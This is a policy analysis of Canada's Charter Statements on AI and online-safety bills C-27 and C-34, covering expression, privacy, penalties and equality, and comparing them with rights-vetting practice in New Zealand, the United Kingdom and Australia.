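Section 4.2 does not cover the Bill of Rights. The C-34 statement refers to the Minister's examination under section 4.1, which is the Charter duty, and section 3 of the Bill of Rights requires no matching statement. This omission matters for AI bills, which tend to create regulators that can impose large penalties without a criminal trial. The Bill of Rights guarantees a fair hearing in more of those cases than the Charter does, but members could read a Charter Statement without learning that.

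### The statement on Bill C-27

François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, introduced Bill C-27 with David Lametti, the Minister of Justice, in June 2022, according to the Government of Canada's *New laws to strengthen Canadians’ privacy protection and trust* (2022). Lametti therefore had to examine a bill he was also promoting. The bill contained a new privacy law for companies, a tribunal to hear privacy appeals, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act.

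Lametti tabled the statement on November 4. In Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022), the discussion of the AI Act covers four sections of the Charter:

| Charter right | What the AI Act would do | The department's defence |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from unreasonable search (section 8) | Let the responsible minister demand companies' records, publish information about dangerous systems and share information within government | Companies expect less privacy in regulated business; courts have upheld similar powers; the Act limits how officials use the information |
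| Expression (section 2(b)) | Restrict some uses of AI and some of what it generates | The Act aims to prevent serious harm and biased results; future regulations must satisfy the Charter |
| Rights of people charged with an offence (section 11) | Create administrative penalties and offences | The penalties are for compliance, not punishment; future rules on them must satisfy the Charter |
| Liberty (section 7) | Allow prison for the most serious offences | The offences cover only blameworthy conduct that can cause serious harm |

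The defence of the prison offences is the most convincing of the four, because the bill itself defined those offences. One covered using personal information to build an AI system while knowing or believing that the information was obtained illegally. Another covered knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that was likely to cause serious harm and then caused it. A reader can compare those definitions with the Act's purpose and judge whether they go too far.

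The defence of the limits on expression is much weaker. The department accepted that the Act could restrict access to what AI systems generate, and that section 2(b) protects people who receive expression as well as those who produce it. But the Act left most of its requirements to regulations, so the department could only point out that those regulations "must satisfy Charter standards". Every regulation in Canada must satisfy them, so this is no reason to think that these ones would.

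The department used the same reasoning for administrative penalties. Cabinet would set the amounts and procedure later, and those rules would also have to meet Charter standards. The size of a penalty helps determine whether section 11 applies, so the department could not really analyse the penalties under that section. The new privacy law, by contrast, capped penalties in the bill itself.

The department gave eight lists of considerations supporting the bill's consistency with the Charter and none of considerations against it. It also concluded that the limits on expression "may be viewed as proportionate", without indicating how likely a court would be to agree. This wording suits the credible argument test, since members can learn from it that the government has an argument, but not how strong its lawyers think that argument is.

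The department was more definite about the offence provisions, reporting that it had found no potential inconsistencies between them and section 11, but it gave no reasons.

### What the C-27 statement left out

The statement does not discuss equality rights, although the AI Act was partly about biased output. A reasonable explanation is that the Charter binds governments, while the Act would have required private companies to discriminate less and so, on its face, helped equality. But members of Parliament also had reason to ask whom the Act would fail to protect. It did not apply to federal government institutions, so it would not have helped someone whom a government system treated unfairly.

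The department also did not discuss the responsible minister's power to order a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Because this power is meant to be used quickly, it could close a business before anyone had heard the owner's side. That raises a question under the fair hearing guarantee in the Bill of Rights. A statement limited to the Charter could easily leave that question out.

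Civil society groups and academics focused on problems that the statement covered lightly or not at all. They objected that the bill left its central term, "high-impact", undefined, that the industry minister would enforce the Act while also promoting the AI industry, and that the government had consulted too few people before introducing the bill. Some asked the government to withdraw the AI Act and start again.

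Champagne responded in late 2023 by proposing amendments, including a list of the kinds of system that would count as high-impact, such as those used in hiring. The change would have shown members much more of what they were voting on. The Charter Statement probably deserves little credit for it, since the department had defended the bill partly by pointing to its reliance on future regulations.

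The bill went to a House committee on April 24, 2023, and was still there when the session ended in January 2025, according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*. No court had the chance to test the department's arguments about the AI Act.

### Bill C-34 and its late statement

Bill C-34, introduced on June 10, 2026 (Parliament of Canada, *C-34*, 2026), is narrower than the failed AI Act but more specific about the products it covers. It would enact the Digital Safety Act, which applies to social media, chatbots and certain other online services. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), it would be among the first Canadian statutes to put safety duties directly on companies that run AI chatbots.

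The Safe Social Media Act would require companies to protect children, act responsibly and be transparent. According to the law firm Burnet, Duckworth & Palmer's *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons*, one of the Act's purposes is to let Canadians benefit from chatbots while reducing the risk of harm. The bill would also ban people under 16 from having social media accounts, though the new Digital Safety Commission could exempt a service from the ban. Most of the constitutional argument so far has been about that ban rather than chatbots.

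Fraser tabled Bill C-34's Charter Statement 131 days after the bill was introduced. Geist found the delay hard to explain, because much of the bill came from the Online Harms Act, Bill C-63, which already had a statement. He thought a plausible reason was that the government found the ban difficult to defend.

That may be right, but C-27 contained no such ban and its statement still took 141 days, which weakens the inference. The government introduced both bills in June, shortly before the House's long summer break. Geist noted, however, that the government had released statements for some bills it introduced after C-34, so the break cannot explain all of the delay.

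The statement still arrived two days before the main debate at second reading, which began on October 21, according to Geist's *Regulator First, Rules Later* (2026). That gave members little time to read it, find experts and prepare questions, but it was far better than receiving it after the vote.

Geist (2026) reports in *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill* that most of the Charter Statement repeats the one on C-63, except for new analysis of the ban and age checks. C-63 covered social media and had no duties for AI chatbots. If Geist's description is complete, the department wrote little or nothing new about the chatbot duties, the part of the new bill that matters most for AI law. But he was writing about the ban and may have left out a short discussion of chatbots.

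The Charter Statements for the two bills also list somewhat different rights. C-63 would have let people complain to the Canadian Human Rights Commission about other users' hate speech, and the list in the Department of Justice Canada's statement on that bill began with freedom of religion. The C-34 list begins with freedom of expression and goes on to liberty, search and seizure, offence rights and equality.

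### Expression and the under-16 ban

The department's C-34 statement defines expression broadly, as any activity that conveys or tries to convey meaning, apart from violence and threats of violence. A ban on social media accounts plainly limits expression under that definition. A post on privacylawyer.ca, a Canadian privacy lawyer's blog, dismissed the idea that the government could get far by denying this. The dispute is therefore about whether the government can justify the limit.

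To justify limiting a right under section 1, the government must show that its aim is important, that the measure helps to achieve it, that the measure impairs the right no more than reasonably necessary, and that the benefits outweigh the harm. Geist (2026), in *Why the Government's Plan for a Social Media Ban in Bill C-34*, expected a court case to depend on the last two requirements.

As evidence of harm, the department offers only a reference to "considerable social science evidence" and a list of risks. Young people's posts may spread widely, be impossible to remove, feed algorithms that encourage excessive use, and attract bullies and groomers. Geist complained that the department cited no studies, case law or foreign experience. He mentioned Australia, where he considers a similar ban ineffective so far, and France, where the Constitutional Council struck down a comparable ban in August.

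The missing evidence matters more to members of Parliament than to a future court, because the government could still produce studies in a lawsuit, but members have to vote before then. Section 4.2 does not require the department to cite studies. The French ruling does not bind Canadian judges, but a statement meant to inform Parliament could reasonably have explained why the government thought its own ban was different.

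The department mainly argues that a service could escape the ban by dealing with the risks to young people, so the ban would fall only on services that had not. Geist thought the department defeated its own argument by accepting that less intrusive safeguards can deal with the same risks. If they can, the government needs to explain why it does not require them instead.

But the ban could make the milder measures work, because a company may have little reason to build good safeguards unless it would otherwise lose all its users under 16. The law professor Emily Laidlaw is similarly sympathetic in *Understanding Social Media Bans and Bill C34’s Proposed “Pause”*. She calls the measure a pause rather than a ban, and considers it softer than Australia's.

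Laidlaw also relies on *Irwin Toy*, the 1989 ruling in which the Supreme Court upheld Quebec's ban on advertising to children under 13 even though the science was contested. Geist regards Laidlaw's defence of the bill as the best one, but reports that even she considers it a close call at best. *Irwin Toy* helps the government on the evidence but less on the extent of the limit, because Quebec restricted what companies could say to children, while C-34 would restrict what teenagers themselves can say.

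The outcome may depend on the order of events. The ban would start once the government brought its provisions into force and cabinet named the services it covered. The rules for exemptions would come from a Commission that does not yet exist. Geist reported that, during the debate, Conservative member Jacob Mantle cited the government's own estimate that the Commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to start operating.

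The bill lets cabinet bring the ban into force before or after companies can apply for exemptions. If cabinet waits until they can apply, the department's argument is fairly strong. If the ban comes first, there would be no exemptions for a year or more, and the argument would have very little to support it. The statement therefore defends a version of the law that the government may not put into effect, at least at first.

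### Expression and chatbots

The duties on chatbot companies also limit expression. Chatbot users have a Charter right to receive information, although the chatbot itself has no Charter rights. In its statement on C-27, the department accepted that rules on AI output could interfere with the users' right. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), an advocacy group, devoted a section of its August analysis of C-34 to the regulation of chatbot outputs.

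Some of the limits look easy to defend. A ban on chatbots posing as doctors withholds very little that users have a right to hear. A rule against encouraging self-harm is also defensible, but a cautious company could apply it by refusing to discuss suicide at all, even with a student writing an essay or someone who has lost a friend to it.

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association's central complaint is this kind of over-compliance. Its executive director, Howard Sapers, said the bill's obligations were so broad that companies would be tempted to do more than the law requires, at the expense of users' expression and privacy. Companies do have that incentive, because they risk a large penalty if they remove too little content but mostly risk annoying their users if they remove too much.

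The bill does include a safeguard for expression, which, according to National Magazine's *Digital Safety Act seen as unconstitutional, unworkable*, provides that social media companies' duties do not require them to limit expression unjustifiably. Anaïs Bussières McNicoll, who directs the association's fundamental freedoms program, wanted the bill to forbid such limits. Under the current wording, the government can tell a court that it never ordered excessive censorship, while companies remain free to carry it out.

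That makes the bill easier to defend under the Charter but may not protect users any better. A Charter Statement is a poor way to notice this problem, because it deals with limits that the law imposes, and the Charter does not bind private companies.

### Searches and private conversations

According to the C-34 statement, a law that authorises a search must balance privacy against the state's interest and intrude on privacy "no more than reasonably necessary". The bill affects privacy in at least three ways: through age checks, the Commission's inspections and the sharing of conversations with the police.

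CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, found some useful limits on age checks. Companies could collect personal information only to check a user's age and would have to destroy it afterwards. The clinic still expected companies facing heavy penalties to choose government ID and facial scans, because those methods are the easiest to defend as effective. Destroying the data would reduce the harm from that choice, but users would still have to hand over the ID or the scan.

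The department's reasoning about inspections under C-27 suggests how the government might defend those in C-34. It argued that businesses have a reduced expectation of privacy when officials need their records to enforce regulations. That argument is persuasive for a chatbot company's safety tests or staff manuals, but much less so for the conversations on its servers. Those belong to users, who may have told the chatbot about an illness or an affair and did not agree to enter a regulated industry.

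Police disclosure is the hardest of the three. In 2022 the department defended letting companies give personal information to the government partly on the ground that companies would make some of those disclosures on their own initiative. That argument would be weaker under C-34, because a company that followed the Commission's guideline on alerting the RCMP would not be acting entirely on its own initiative.

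The government would still have a strong reason for the guideline, since a warning could save lives. MediaPolicy.ca says the mass killing at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, looms over the bill, and Marc Miller, the culture minister responsible for it, mentioned the killing to the committee. The legal question would be whether the guideline limited disclosure to serious threats or pushed companies to report every dark remark to the police.

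### Penalties and liberty

Section 11 protects people charged with an offence. The department explains in the C-34 statement that it applies when the proceedings are criminal or the consequences are truly penal. A fine can count as penal if it is out of proportion to what the regulator needs to achieve its purpose.

C-34 has two sets of penalties. The Commission could impose administrative penalties, and courts could impose fines for offences such as disobeying the Commission or obstructing an inspector. Fasken's *Government of Canada introduces the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) gives the maximums, and in each case the higher of the two figures applies:

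| Type | Share of global revenue | Fixed amount |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative penalty | 3% | $10 million |
| Fine on summary conviction (the simpler criminal procedure) | 4% | $15 million |
| Fine on conviction on indictment (the more serious procedure) | 5% | $20 million |

A company with $50 billion in revenue could therefore face an administrative penalty of $1.5 billion without a criminal trial, and a fine of $2.5 billion after a conviction on indictment. Because the gap is fairly small, a company could argue that an administrative penalty near the maximum amounts to punishment.

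The government could reply that only a large penalty would influence a very large company, so $1.5 billion may be necessary for compliance. In the C-27 statement, the department also relied on the privacy law's express aim of promoting compliance, its cap on penalties, the absence of a minimum penalty and the tribunal's discretion. These arguments are reasonable, though a stated aim should not count for much if the amounts are punitive in practice.

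Even if the government successfully argues that these penalties are not criminal, the company still has an interest in a fair hearing before the Commission. Section 11 would not guarantee one, but section 2(e) of the Bill of Rights might. The stronger the government's argument, the more the Bill of Rights matters, but section 4.2 does not cover it.

The C-34 statement also lists the right to liberty in section 7. A law that affects liberty must not be arbitrary, cover conduct unrelated to its purpose, or have effects grossly out of proportion to that purpose. C-27 clearly affected liberty because some of its AI offences carried prison terms. The maximum penalties that Fasken lists for C-34 are all financial, and section 7 does not protect property, so liberty is likely to be a smaller issue for companies than the other rights. It could still matter for an individual if officials used the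 Act's enforcement powers against them.

### Equality

Section 15 of the Charter forbids discrimination on several grounds, including age. The under-16 ban explicitly distinguishes by age, so the department had to address equality in a way it had not for C-27. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Social media ban for under-16s consistent with Charter, government says* that the department thought the bill might engage equality rights as well as expression and privacy.

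Age limits are common in law, and courts do not treat every one as discrimination. The government can reasonably say that younger people are more vulnerable to grooming and bullying. But a single cut-off treats a cautious 15-year-old who uses social media to find other gay teenagers the same as an eight-year-old. The ban could deprive some teenagers of support as well as protect them from danger.

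The Canadian Bar Association's *The Safe Social Media Act falls short on kids’ online safety* calls for amendments to protect children's distinct rights. Geist also insists that children have their own rights and are not just people for the law to protect. The ban may still be justified, but the government cannot fully answer a child's claim by pointing to its good intentions towards children.

### From second reading to committee

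In mid-October, C-34 was still waiting for its second reading debate. By November 5 it had reached the House heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting the week of November 16. On November 24, Bussières McNicoll told the committee that some definitions of harmful content were broad and vague enough to cover speech that was merely unpopular or political. She also asked that companies continually assess whether their safety measures put Charter rights at risk (Karadeglija, 2026, *L'Association canadienne des libertés civiles s'inquiète du projet de loi C-34*).

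That request would extend the idea behind a Charter Statement to the companies. It has a clear advantage over the government's version because it would apply to the measures companies actually adopt. But it would also make private businesses judge Charter rights, and they might do so no more critically than the government does.

When Miller appeared before the committee on December 1, Conservative Roman Baber argued that the bill could lead to the censorship of lawful speech because it defined hateful content more broadly than criminal law does. Miller replied that the bill was regulatory rather than criminal, according to Noovo Info's *Ottawa pourrait finalement modifier le projet de loi sur la sécurité numérique* (2026). He did not think the criticisms about expression were well founded so far, but he told reporters he was open to reasonable amendments.

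Miller explains why the definitions differ but does not answer Baber's worry. Parliament can regulate harmful speech without making it a crime, but a user whose lawful post is removed still loses the chance to express something, whichever kind of law led to the removal.

The committee was still considering the bill on December 5 and had not yet amended it, so the Charter Statement could not have changed the bill's text by then. The private examination may have changed the text before June, but there is no public record of that.

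The statement has had more effect on the argument outside Parliament. Within two days of its release, Geist had published a detailed reply to the department's reasoning about exemptions, which he could not have done with a certificate. Members opposed to the ban then raised similar points in the House about timing, but Geist had been making those points since June, so this is weak evidence that members used the statement.

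### The 2026 privacy bill

In June 2026 the government also gave notice of a long-promised update to the privacy law for companies, with protections for children's data, according to Global News' *Liberals to introduce privacy reform bill expected to address AI, data* (2026). The update became Bill C-36, which Geist describes as working in partnership with C-34. The Charter Statement for C-36 was public by October 9, before the one for C-34.

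The two bills are closely connected for chatbots. C-34 deals with what a chatbot does to its user, but the company may also hold years of that user's private conversations, and how it handles them is a matter for privacy law.

The last attempt at this reform was the privacy part of C-27, which the Department of Justice Canada analyzed under the Charter in 2022. The main problem was the disclosure of personal information to the government without the person's knowledge or consent. The department argued that the bill gave officials no new power to demand information. They would still need separate legal authority, such as a warrant, and the bill would only stop privacy law from blocking the disclosure.

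That argument is sound when officials have a warrant. It also fits *Spencer* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that the existing privacy law did not itself authorise the police to obtain an internet user's identity from a service provider. The argument is weaker for voluntary disclosures, where no judge has reviewed the request. If C-36 keeps the same rules, an assessment of the bill should start with those disclosures.

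The department also argued that the 2022 limits on how companies use personal information were compatible with commercial expression, because they relied mainly on consent and allowed for legitimate business uses. That argument might not hold for a law on AI training data. A company that trains a model on millions of people's posts cannot easily ask each of them for consent, so a strict consent rule would restrict it far more than it would restrict a shop with a mailing list.

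### The case for and against the statements

Law professors have criticised Charter statements on two grounds. Wade Wright objected that section 4.2 privileges the Charter over the rest of the Constitution, while Geist criticised the quality of the reasoning in a particular statement. Geist's objection is more serious for C-34, because the department addressed the right that matters most to the ban but left out the evidence members would need to judge it.

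In its explanatory note, the department says that Charter Statements provide legal information to support debate and share "some of the key considerations" behind the Minister's review, leaving Parliament to raise others. On that view, it is unfair to criticise a statement for being incomplete. The government is also legitimately worried that a frank list of a bill's weaknesses would help anyone challenging it in court.

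But readers may take the statements to mean more than the department says they do. The headline on Karadeglija's report on C-34 was that the government considered the ban consistent with the Charter. That fairly summarized the department's position, but most people who saw it would reasonably assume that government lawyers had concluded the ban was likely to survive a court challenge. Under the credible argument test, Fraser could have tabled the same statement even if his lawyers expected to lose in court.

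The worry about helping opponents is also weaker for a bill as prominent as C-34. Civil liberties groups and law professors had published their objections months before the statement appeared. A paragraph acknowledging the strongest objections would have let members see which ones the government took seriously, while giving a future litigant almost no new information.

Amendments could soon make the C-34 statement out of date. According to Geist, Miller suggested in October that the committee itself might set the criteria for exempting services from the ban. The department's defence of the ban depends on that exemption, and the easier the criteria are to meet, the stronger the defence would be. Section 4.2 does not require the Minister to table a new statement, whichever criteria the committee chooses.

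## Reporting duties in New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Australia

Canada's House of Commons has received only one inconsistency report since 1960, too few to show what effect these reports usually have. By May 2026, New Zealand's Attorney-General had told Parliament that 105 bills appeared to breach protected rights. The Ministry of Justice, which keeps the list, labels 53 of them government bills.

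The United Kingdom and Australia instead require someone to give an opinion on a bill even if nothing is wrong with it. The law professor Janet McLean compared all these systems in an expert report for Schmidt's case, and the Federal Court relied on her report in 2016.

| | New Zealand | United Kingdom | Australian Capital Territory | Victoria | Australia (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A bill appears inconsistent | Every government bill | Every government bill | Every bill | Every bill |
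| Author | Attorney-General | Minister in charge of the bill | Attorney-General | Member introducing the bill | Member introducing the bill |
| Threshold for an adverse finding | Unjustified limit on a right | Bill not likely to survive in court | Unjustified limit on a right | Unjustified limit on a right | Incompatible with seven treaties |
| Published reasons | Yes | Usually brief | Access disputed | Yes | Assessment required |
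| Committee | The one studying the bill | Joint Committee on Human Rights | Assembly's scrutiny committee | Scrutiny of Acts and Regulations Committee | Parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights |
| What courts can do later | Declare the law inconsistent | Declare the law incompatible | Declare the law incompatible | Declare the law inconsistent | No ruling under this scheme |

An adverse finding does not stop a bill in any of these places, and a court's declaration leaves the law in force.

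### New Zealand's section 7 reports

The *New Zealand Bill of Rights Act* is an ordinary statute, like the Canadian Bill of Rights. Section 7 requires the Attorney-General to report any provision in a bill that "appears to be inconsistent" with the protected rights. Canada's Minister has to ascertain whether a provision *is* inconsistent, and the Canadian courts relied heavily on the certainty this implies. New Zealand's wording suits a lower threshold, because a provision can appear inconsistent even when there is a reasonable argument that it is consistent.

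The duty covers bills from any member. A report on a government bill is due when it is introduced, and a report on any other bill as soon as practicable afterwards, according to MacBean's Parliamentary Library paper, *New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990: options for reform*.

The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *The Attorney-General's Reporting Function under Section 7* explains that officials write their advice before a cabinet committee approves a government bill for introduction. The Ministry normally writes this advice, but the Crown Law Office writes it if the Ministry developed the bill. This avoids some of the conflict of interest in Canada, where the Department of Justice vets bills that its own minister sponsors.

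Officials first ask whether a provision limits a right, then whether the limit is reasonable and can be justified. The second step depends on evidence, which puts members outside the government at a disadvantage. After a critical report on a bill to cap political donations, the bill's sponsor, Golriz Ghahraman, told the NZ Herald that the Attorney-General accepted that caps could in theory be justified but needed to see more information. For a government bill, officials can usually find such information in cabinet papers. Some critical reports on members' bills may therefore reflect a lack of evidence more than a flaw in the policy.

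New Zealand's Attorney-General personally decides whether to report. In *Boscawen* (2009), the Court of Appeal refused to review a decision not to report, because it considered reporting part of the legislative process. The House was entitled to the Attorney-General's "genuinely held view", even if others thought that view was wrong.

Because of this discretion, 105 is probably an undercount of the bills with serious problems. In *Bill of Yeah Rights*, Price (2010) was astonished that the original Electoral Finance Bill had not received a report. He also wrote that an Attorney-General seemed to have overruled officials who wanted a report on the Foreshore and Seabed Bill.

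New Zealand has usually published the officials' advice since 2003, even when the Attorney-General makes no report. The Ministry of Justice's *Advice on consistency of Bills with the Bill of Rights Act* has 68 entries for 2026, and officials considered at least one right in 53 of them. When a bill did get a report, the Attorney-General keeps legal privilege over any unpublished advice on it, so members of Parliament have to rely on the reasons in the report.

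Canada's government treats all advice from its rights vetting as privileged. New Zealand's practice shows that officials can keep writing advice on nearly every bill when they expect the public to read it, although they may be less frank than in private.

### What happened to the bills

The Ministry's list does not show what happened to each bill, but two ministers have given totals. Simon Power, then Minister of Justice, gave one set in a speech that Price quoted in November 2010. Christopher Finlayson, then Attorney-General, gave another set in March 2014, which MacBean reported.

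| | November 2010 | March 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Bills reported | 57 | 62 |
| Withdrawn, defeated or otherwise not enacted | 21 | 22 |
| Amended to deal with the inconsistency | 10 | Included in 36 enacted |
| Enacted unchanged | 20 | Included in 36 enacted |
| Still before the House | 6 | 4 |

Government bills did far better than the others. They accounted for 19 of the 20 that had passed unchanged by 2010. By 2014 Finlayson counted 30 government bills with adverse reports, of which only one had failed. Of the 32 other bills, 21 had failed. (The Ministry's labels give a slightly different split, with 32 government bills by then.)

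Most private members' bills fail even without a report, so a bill's failure after a report doesn't show that the report caused it. The ten bills amended to deal with the inconsistency are better evidence that reports have an effect. They made up about a fifth of the 51 bills that Parliament had finished with by 2010.

The share for government bills was probably somewhat higher, but cannot have been much more than a third. The Ministry labels 28 of the bills reported by 2010 as government bills. Since 19 of them passed unchanged, at most nine could have been amended, and some of those may still have been before the House.

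The Attorney-General has reported on another 43 bills since Finlayson's count, including 21 government bills. Most of those 21 dealt with crime, driving offences or policing. Three of the most recent were a 2024 bill on gangs, a 2025 bill on elections and a 2026 bill to let police order people to move on.

### A council's seats and a ban on party pills

In 2022 Rotorua's district council wanted equal numbers of Māori and general seats. The law on local elections ties the number of Māori seats to population, and Rotorua's Māori electoral population was only about 28% of the total. The council therefore promoted a bill, sponsored by a Labour MP, to exempt itself from this rule. RNZ's *Labour intends reassessing Rotorua electoral bill* (2022) describes the plan as three Māori seats, three general seats and four seats elected by everyone, plus the mayor.

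The bill had already passed its first vote when David Parker, the Labour government's Attorney-General, reported in April that it discriminated against general voters without justification. Deputy Prime Minister Grant Robertson, who had voted for the bill, then said it would have to be paused and reassessed.

The bill then lost Labour's support, according to 1News' *Council pulls support of controversial Rotorua Māori wards bill* (2023). The council paused the bill and voted the following February to withdraw its own support. By then the city had a new mayor, who had promised to scrap the bill. The NZ Herald reported soon afterwards that the bill had been withdrawn from Parliament. The bill had cost the council $146,416, nearly all in legal fees.

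The report clearly mattered, since a senior minister who had voted for the bill changed his position within weeks and cited the report as his reason. But the bill was already controversial, and it was a local bill, so the government could drop it without giving up a policy of its own.

The government had much more at stake in its 2007 bill to ban BZP, a stimulant sold in party pills. If someone was caught with more than a set amount of certain drugs, New Zealand's drug law presumed an intent to supply unless the accused proved otherwise. The bill extended this presumption to BZP, although the Supreme Court had found earlier that year, in *Hansen*, that it was inconsistent with the right to be presumed innocent.

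Kelly recounts in *Judicial Review as No fault Insurance NZ Bill of Rights Act* that the Attorney-General reported the bill as inconsistent with *Hansen*, and Parliament passed it without amendment. The report was very well founded. New Zealand's highest court had just decided the same point, so members could not dismiss the warning as one lawyer's guess.

Canada's only report also concerned a presumption of guilt, but that clause came from the Senate, whereas cabinet had chosen New Zealand's clause. The clauses' origins probably explain the different results better than anything in the two reports.

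### When reports become routine

New Zealand governments introduced bills on the register of child sex offenders in 2015, 2017, 2021 and 2024. The Attorney-General reported all four, each time citing the right not to be tried or punished twice for the same offence. National and Labour governments both went ahead with such bills, and by the later ones ministers must have known that the Attorney-General would raise the same objection.

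*Parliamentary Scrutiny of Human Rights in New Zealand* (McGregor and Wilson, 2019) cites the legal scholar Andrew Geddis, who argues that limits on the rights of unpopular groups don't provoke enough public anger to make members defy their parties. The sex offender register fits that explanation well, since few voters will punish a member for being too hard on offenders.

Since July 2014 the House has sent each section 7 report to a select committee, usually the one studying the bill, and the committee must report back on it. Before then, a committee could ignore the report completely, as the parliamentary lawyer Catherine Rodgers complained in 2012. Geddis looked at early cases under the new rule and found "cautious reason for hope" that committees would sometimes get bills changed.

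The political scientists Janet Hiebert and James Kelly were less hopeful. They found a strong rights culture among New Zealand's officials, but thought cabinet still dominated Parliament and could go ahead with a bill despite rights concerns. McGregor and Wilson add that the Attorney-General sometimes votes for a bill after reporting against it.

As in Canada, New Zealand's duty to report arises when a bill is introduced and does not cover later amendments. A parliamentary committee rejected proposals to extend it to them in 2003. The government now publishes disclosure statements on some of its own substantive amendments, which indicate whether the Attorney-General received advice about possible inconsistencies.

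### Ministers' statements in the United Kingdom

Section 19 of the UK's Human Rights Act 1998 requires the minister in charge of a bill to state either that the bill is compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, or that the minister cannot say so but the government wants to proceed anyway.

Under internal guidance, ministers were to be satisfied that the balance of arguments favoured the bill surviving in court. The law professor David Feldman, whom McLean cited, suggested that this worked as a "51 per cent probability test", which is very close to the more-likely-than-not test that Schmidt wanted. The British experience undermines any claim that ministers could not work with such a test, though it does not settle what Canada's statute means.

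British ministers have rarely declined to call a bill compatible. FitzGibbon, in *Incompatible*, counted three cases up to the Illegal Migration Bill. He left out the UK Human Rights Blog's *Lords Reform Bill incompatible with human rights law, says Deputy Prime Minister* (2012), which described another, and the Safety of Rwanda Bill followed in December 2023. That makes at least five:

| Bill | Main rights problem | Result |
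|---|---|---|
| Local Government Bill, 2000 | Kept a ban on councils promoting homosexuality | Passed; Parliament repealed the ban in 2003 |
| Communications Bill, 2003 | Banned paid political advertising on television and radio | Passed; courts later upheld the ban |
| House of Lords Reform Bill, 2012 | Prisoners could not vote in the new elections | The government abandoned it after a rebellion by its own members |
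| Illegal Migration Bill, 2023 | Detention and removal of people who arrive illegally | Passed |
| Safety of Rwanda Bill, 2023 | Required officials to treat Rwanda as safe for asylum seekers | Passed |

The warning about the advertising ban proved mistaken. The minister could not say that the ban was compatible with human rights, but Parliament passed it anyway, and the courts found that it respected free expression. The government kept its policy, which suggests that a mistaken report need not do much harm, though this is only one case.

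A negative statement falls short of an admission that the bill is incompatible. In the statement on the Illegal Migration Bill, which Foster quotes in *Hubris and calculation*, the minister was "unable to make a statement" that the bill was compatible. A minister who thought the bill had an even chance of being compatible could honestly sign that.

The statement still led journalists to ask whether the bill was illegal, according to *Is the Illegal Migration Act itself illegal?* (Kavanagh, 2023). No British court could have struck the bill down for breaching the Convention once it became law, so the statement mainly affected the political argument.

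The minister usually gives only general reasons, in notes published with the bill, though some bills come with a detailed memorandum. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, can then reach its own view. In 2023 the committee found that the Illegal Migration Bill would breach several of the country's human rights obligations, and Parliament passed it that summer. Price was not sure in 2010 that any British law had ever passed after an adverse report from the committee.

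In 2022 the British government proposed to abolish the section 19 statement as part of a new Bill of Rights, presumably because ministers found the statement at least inconvenient. The government argued in its memorandum that the new bill was itself compatible with the Convention. The joint committee defended the statement under the heading "In praise of section 19" in *Legislative Scrutiny Bill of Rights Bill* (2023), and the government later dropped its plan.

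### Reasons and committees in Australia

Australia's main contribution is to require someone to explain the opinion and someone else to check it. The Australian Capital Territory, which contains Canberra, requires its Attorney-General to state in writing whether each government bill is consistent with human rights. The Attorney-General's record of the reasoning behind these statements has caused controversy because others could not always see it.

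The state of Victoria goes further by requiring the member introducing a bill to make a statement explaining why it is compatible with human rights, or describing the nature and extent of any incompatibility. In practice, the statement covers the purpose and extent of any limit on a right and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. A Victorian minister introducing Canada's Bill C-34 would have had to discuss the alternatives to banning under-16s from social media before the debate, and then state whether the bill was compatible.

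Victoria's parliament can also override its human rights charter. The member responsible has to explain the exceptional circumstances, and the override expires after five years, as overrides do under section 33 of Canada's Charter. An overriding bill does not need a statement of compatibility, so Parliament gets less analysis when it probably needs it most.

McLean found that scrutiny committees in the Territory and in Victoria frequently disagree with the official assessment. Victoria has not always amended those bills, but it publishes both the committee's objections and the minister's replies. Members can therefore compare two legal views, which Canada's House cannot do when its Minister stays silent.

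A tally of adverse statements would tell little about these systems, because most of the criticism comes from the committees.

Australia has no federal bill of rights, so members introducing federal bills have to assess them against seven human rights treaties. According to its *Scrutiny reports*, the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights publishes a first assessment and later a concluded view, usually reporting in each week when both houses sit. It published three reports between February and the end of March 2025.

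The same committee examines regulations and similar instruments after they are registered. That would be useful for AI law, because members who had questioned how a vague power in a bill would affect rights could later examine the rules a regulator made under it. Canada divides this work, and its joint committee on regulations considers rights as only one of many criteria.

Even frequent reports can come too late. In November 2024 the Australian Parliament passed its ban on social media accounts for under-16s about a week after the government introduced it, which left too little time for any committee to do much with the bill.

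### New Zealand's online safety bill

None of the bills on New Zealand's 2026 advice list has AI in its title. The closest match to Canada's C-34 is a government bill, the Online Safety (Minimum Age and Child Safety Risk Assessment) Bill. Officials considered its effect on freedom of expression, protection from unreasonable search and the presumption of innocence. They published their advice in the ordinary way, so the Attorney-General presumably made no section 7 report.

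The first two rights also appear in Canada's Charter Statement on C-34. The presumption of innocence often comes up in New Zealand when a bill makes defendants prove their defence, a technical point that people could easily miss in a general debate about children and social media.

Unlike Canada's statement, New Zealand's list of rights does not include discrimination, probably because the country's law against age discrimination protects only people aged 16 and over. A review can cover only the rights it uses, and the right against age discrimination does not protect the people most affected here, who are under 16.

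### Will governments report against themselves?

The Federal Court thought a Canadian government was unlikely to report against its own bill because doing so would be politically damaging. Governments in New Zealand, however, have reported against their own bills about three times every two years since 1991.

Attorneys-General have also reported against their own government's bills at politically awkward times. In 2023 Labour's Attorney-General did so on a bill about ram raids, in which thieves drive cars into shops. According to the NZ Herald, the government was pushing the bill forward under urgency in the last sitting week of that Parliament, when law and order was a live political issue.

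The 53 reports show that cabinet government can survive such reports. New Zealand's Attorney-General can give a legal opinion against a bill and still vote for it on policy grounds, and so does not face the choice Fulton described between resigning and giving in. The reports do not prove the judge wrong about Canada, because he knew about New Zealand and was writing about Canada "under present political trends".

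New Zealand's Attorney-General also finds it easier to report a problem because the bill is usually someone else's. A British minister who reports one has to question the legality of a bill that he or she is about to defend, which may be one reason the British total is much smaller. The two countries also have different thresholds and publication rules, so the totals cannot show how much it matters who writes the report.

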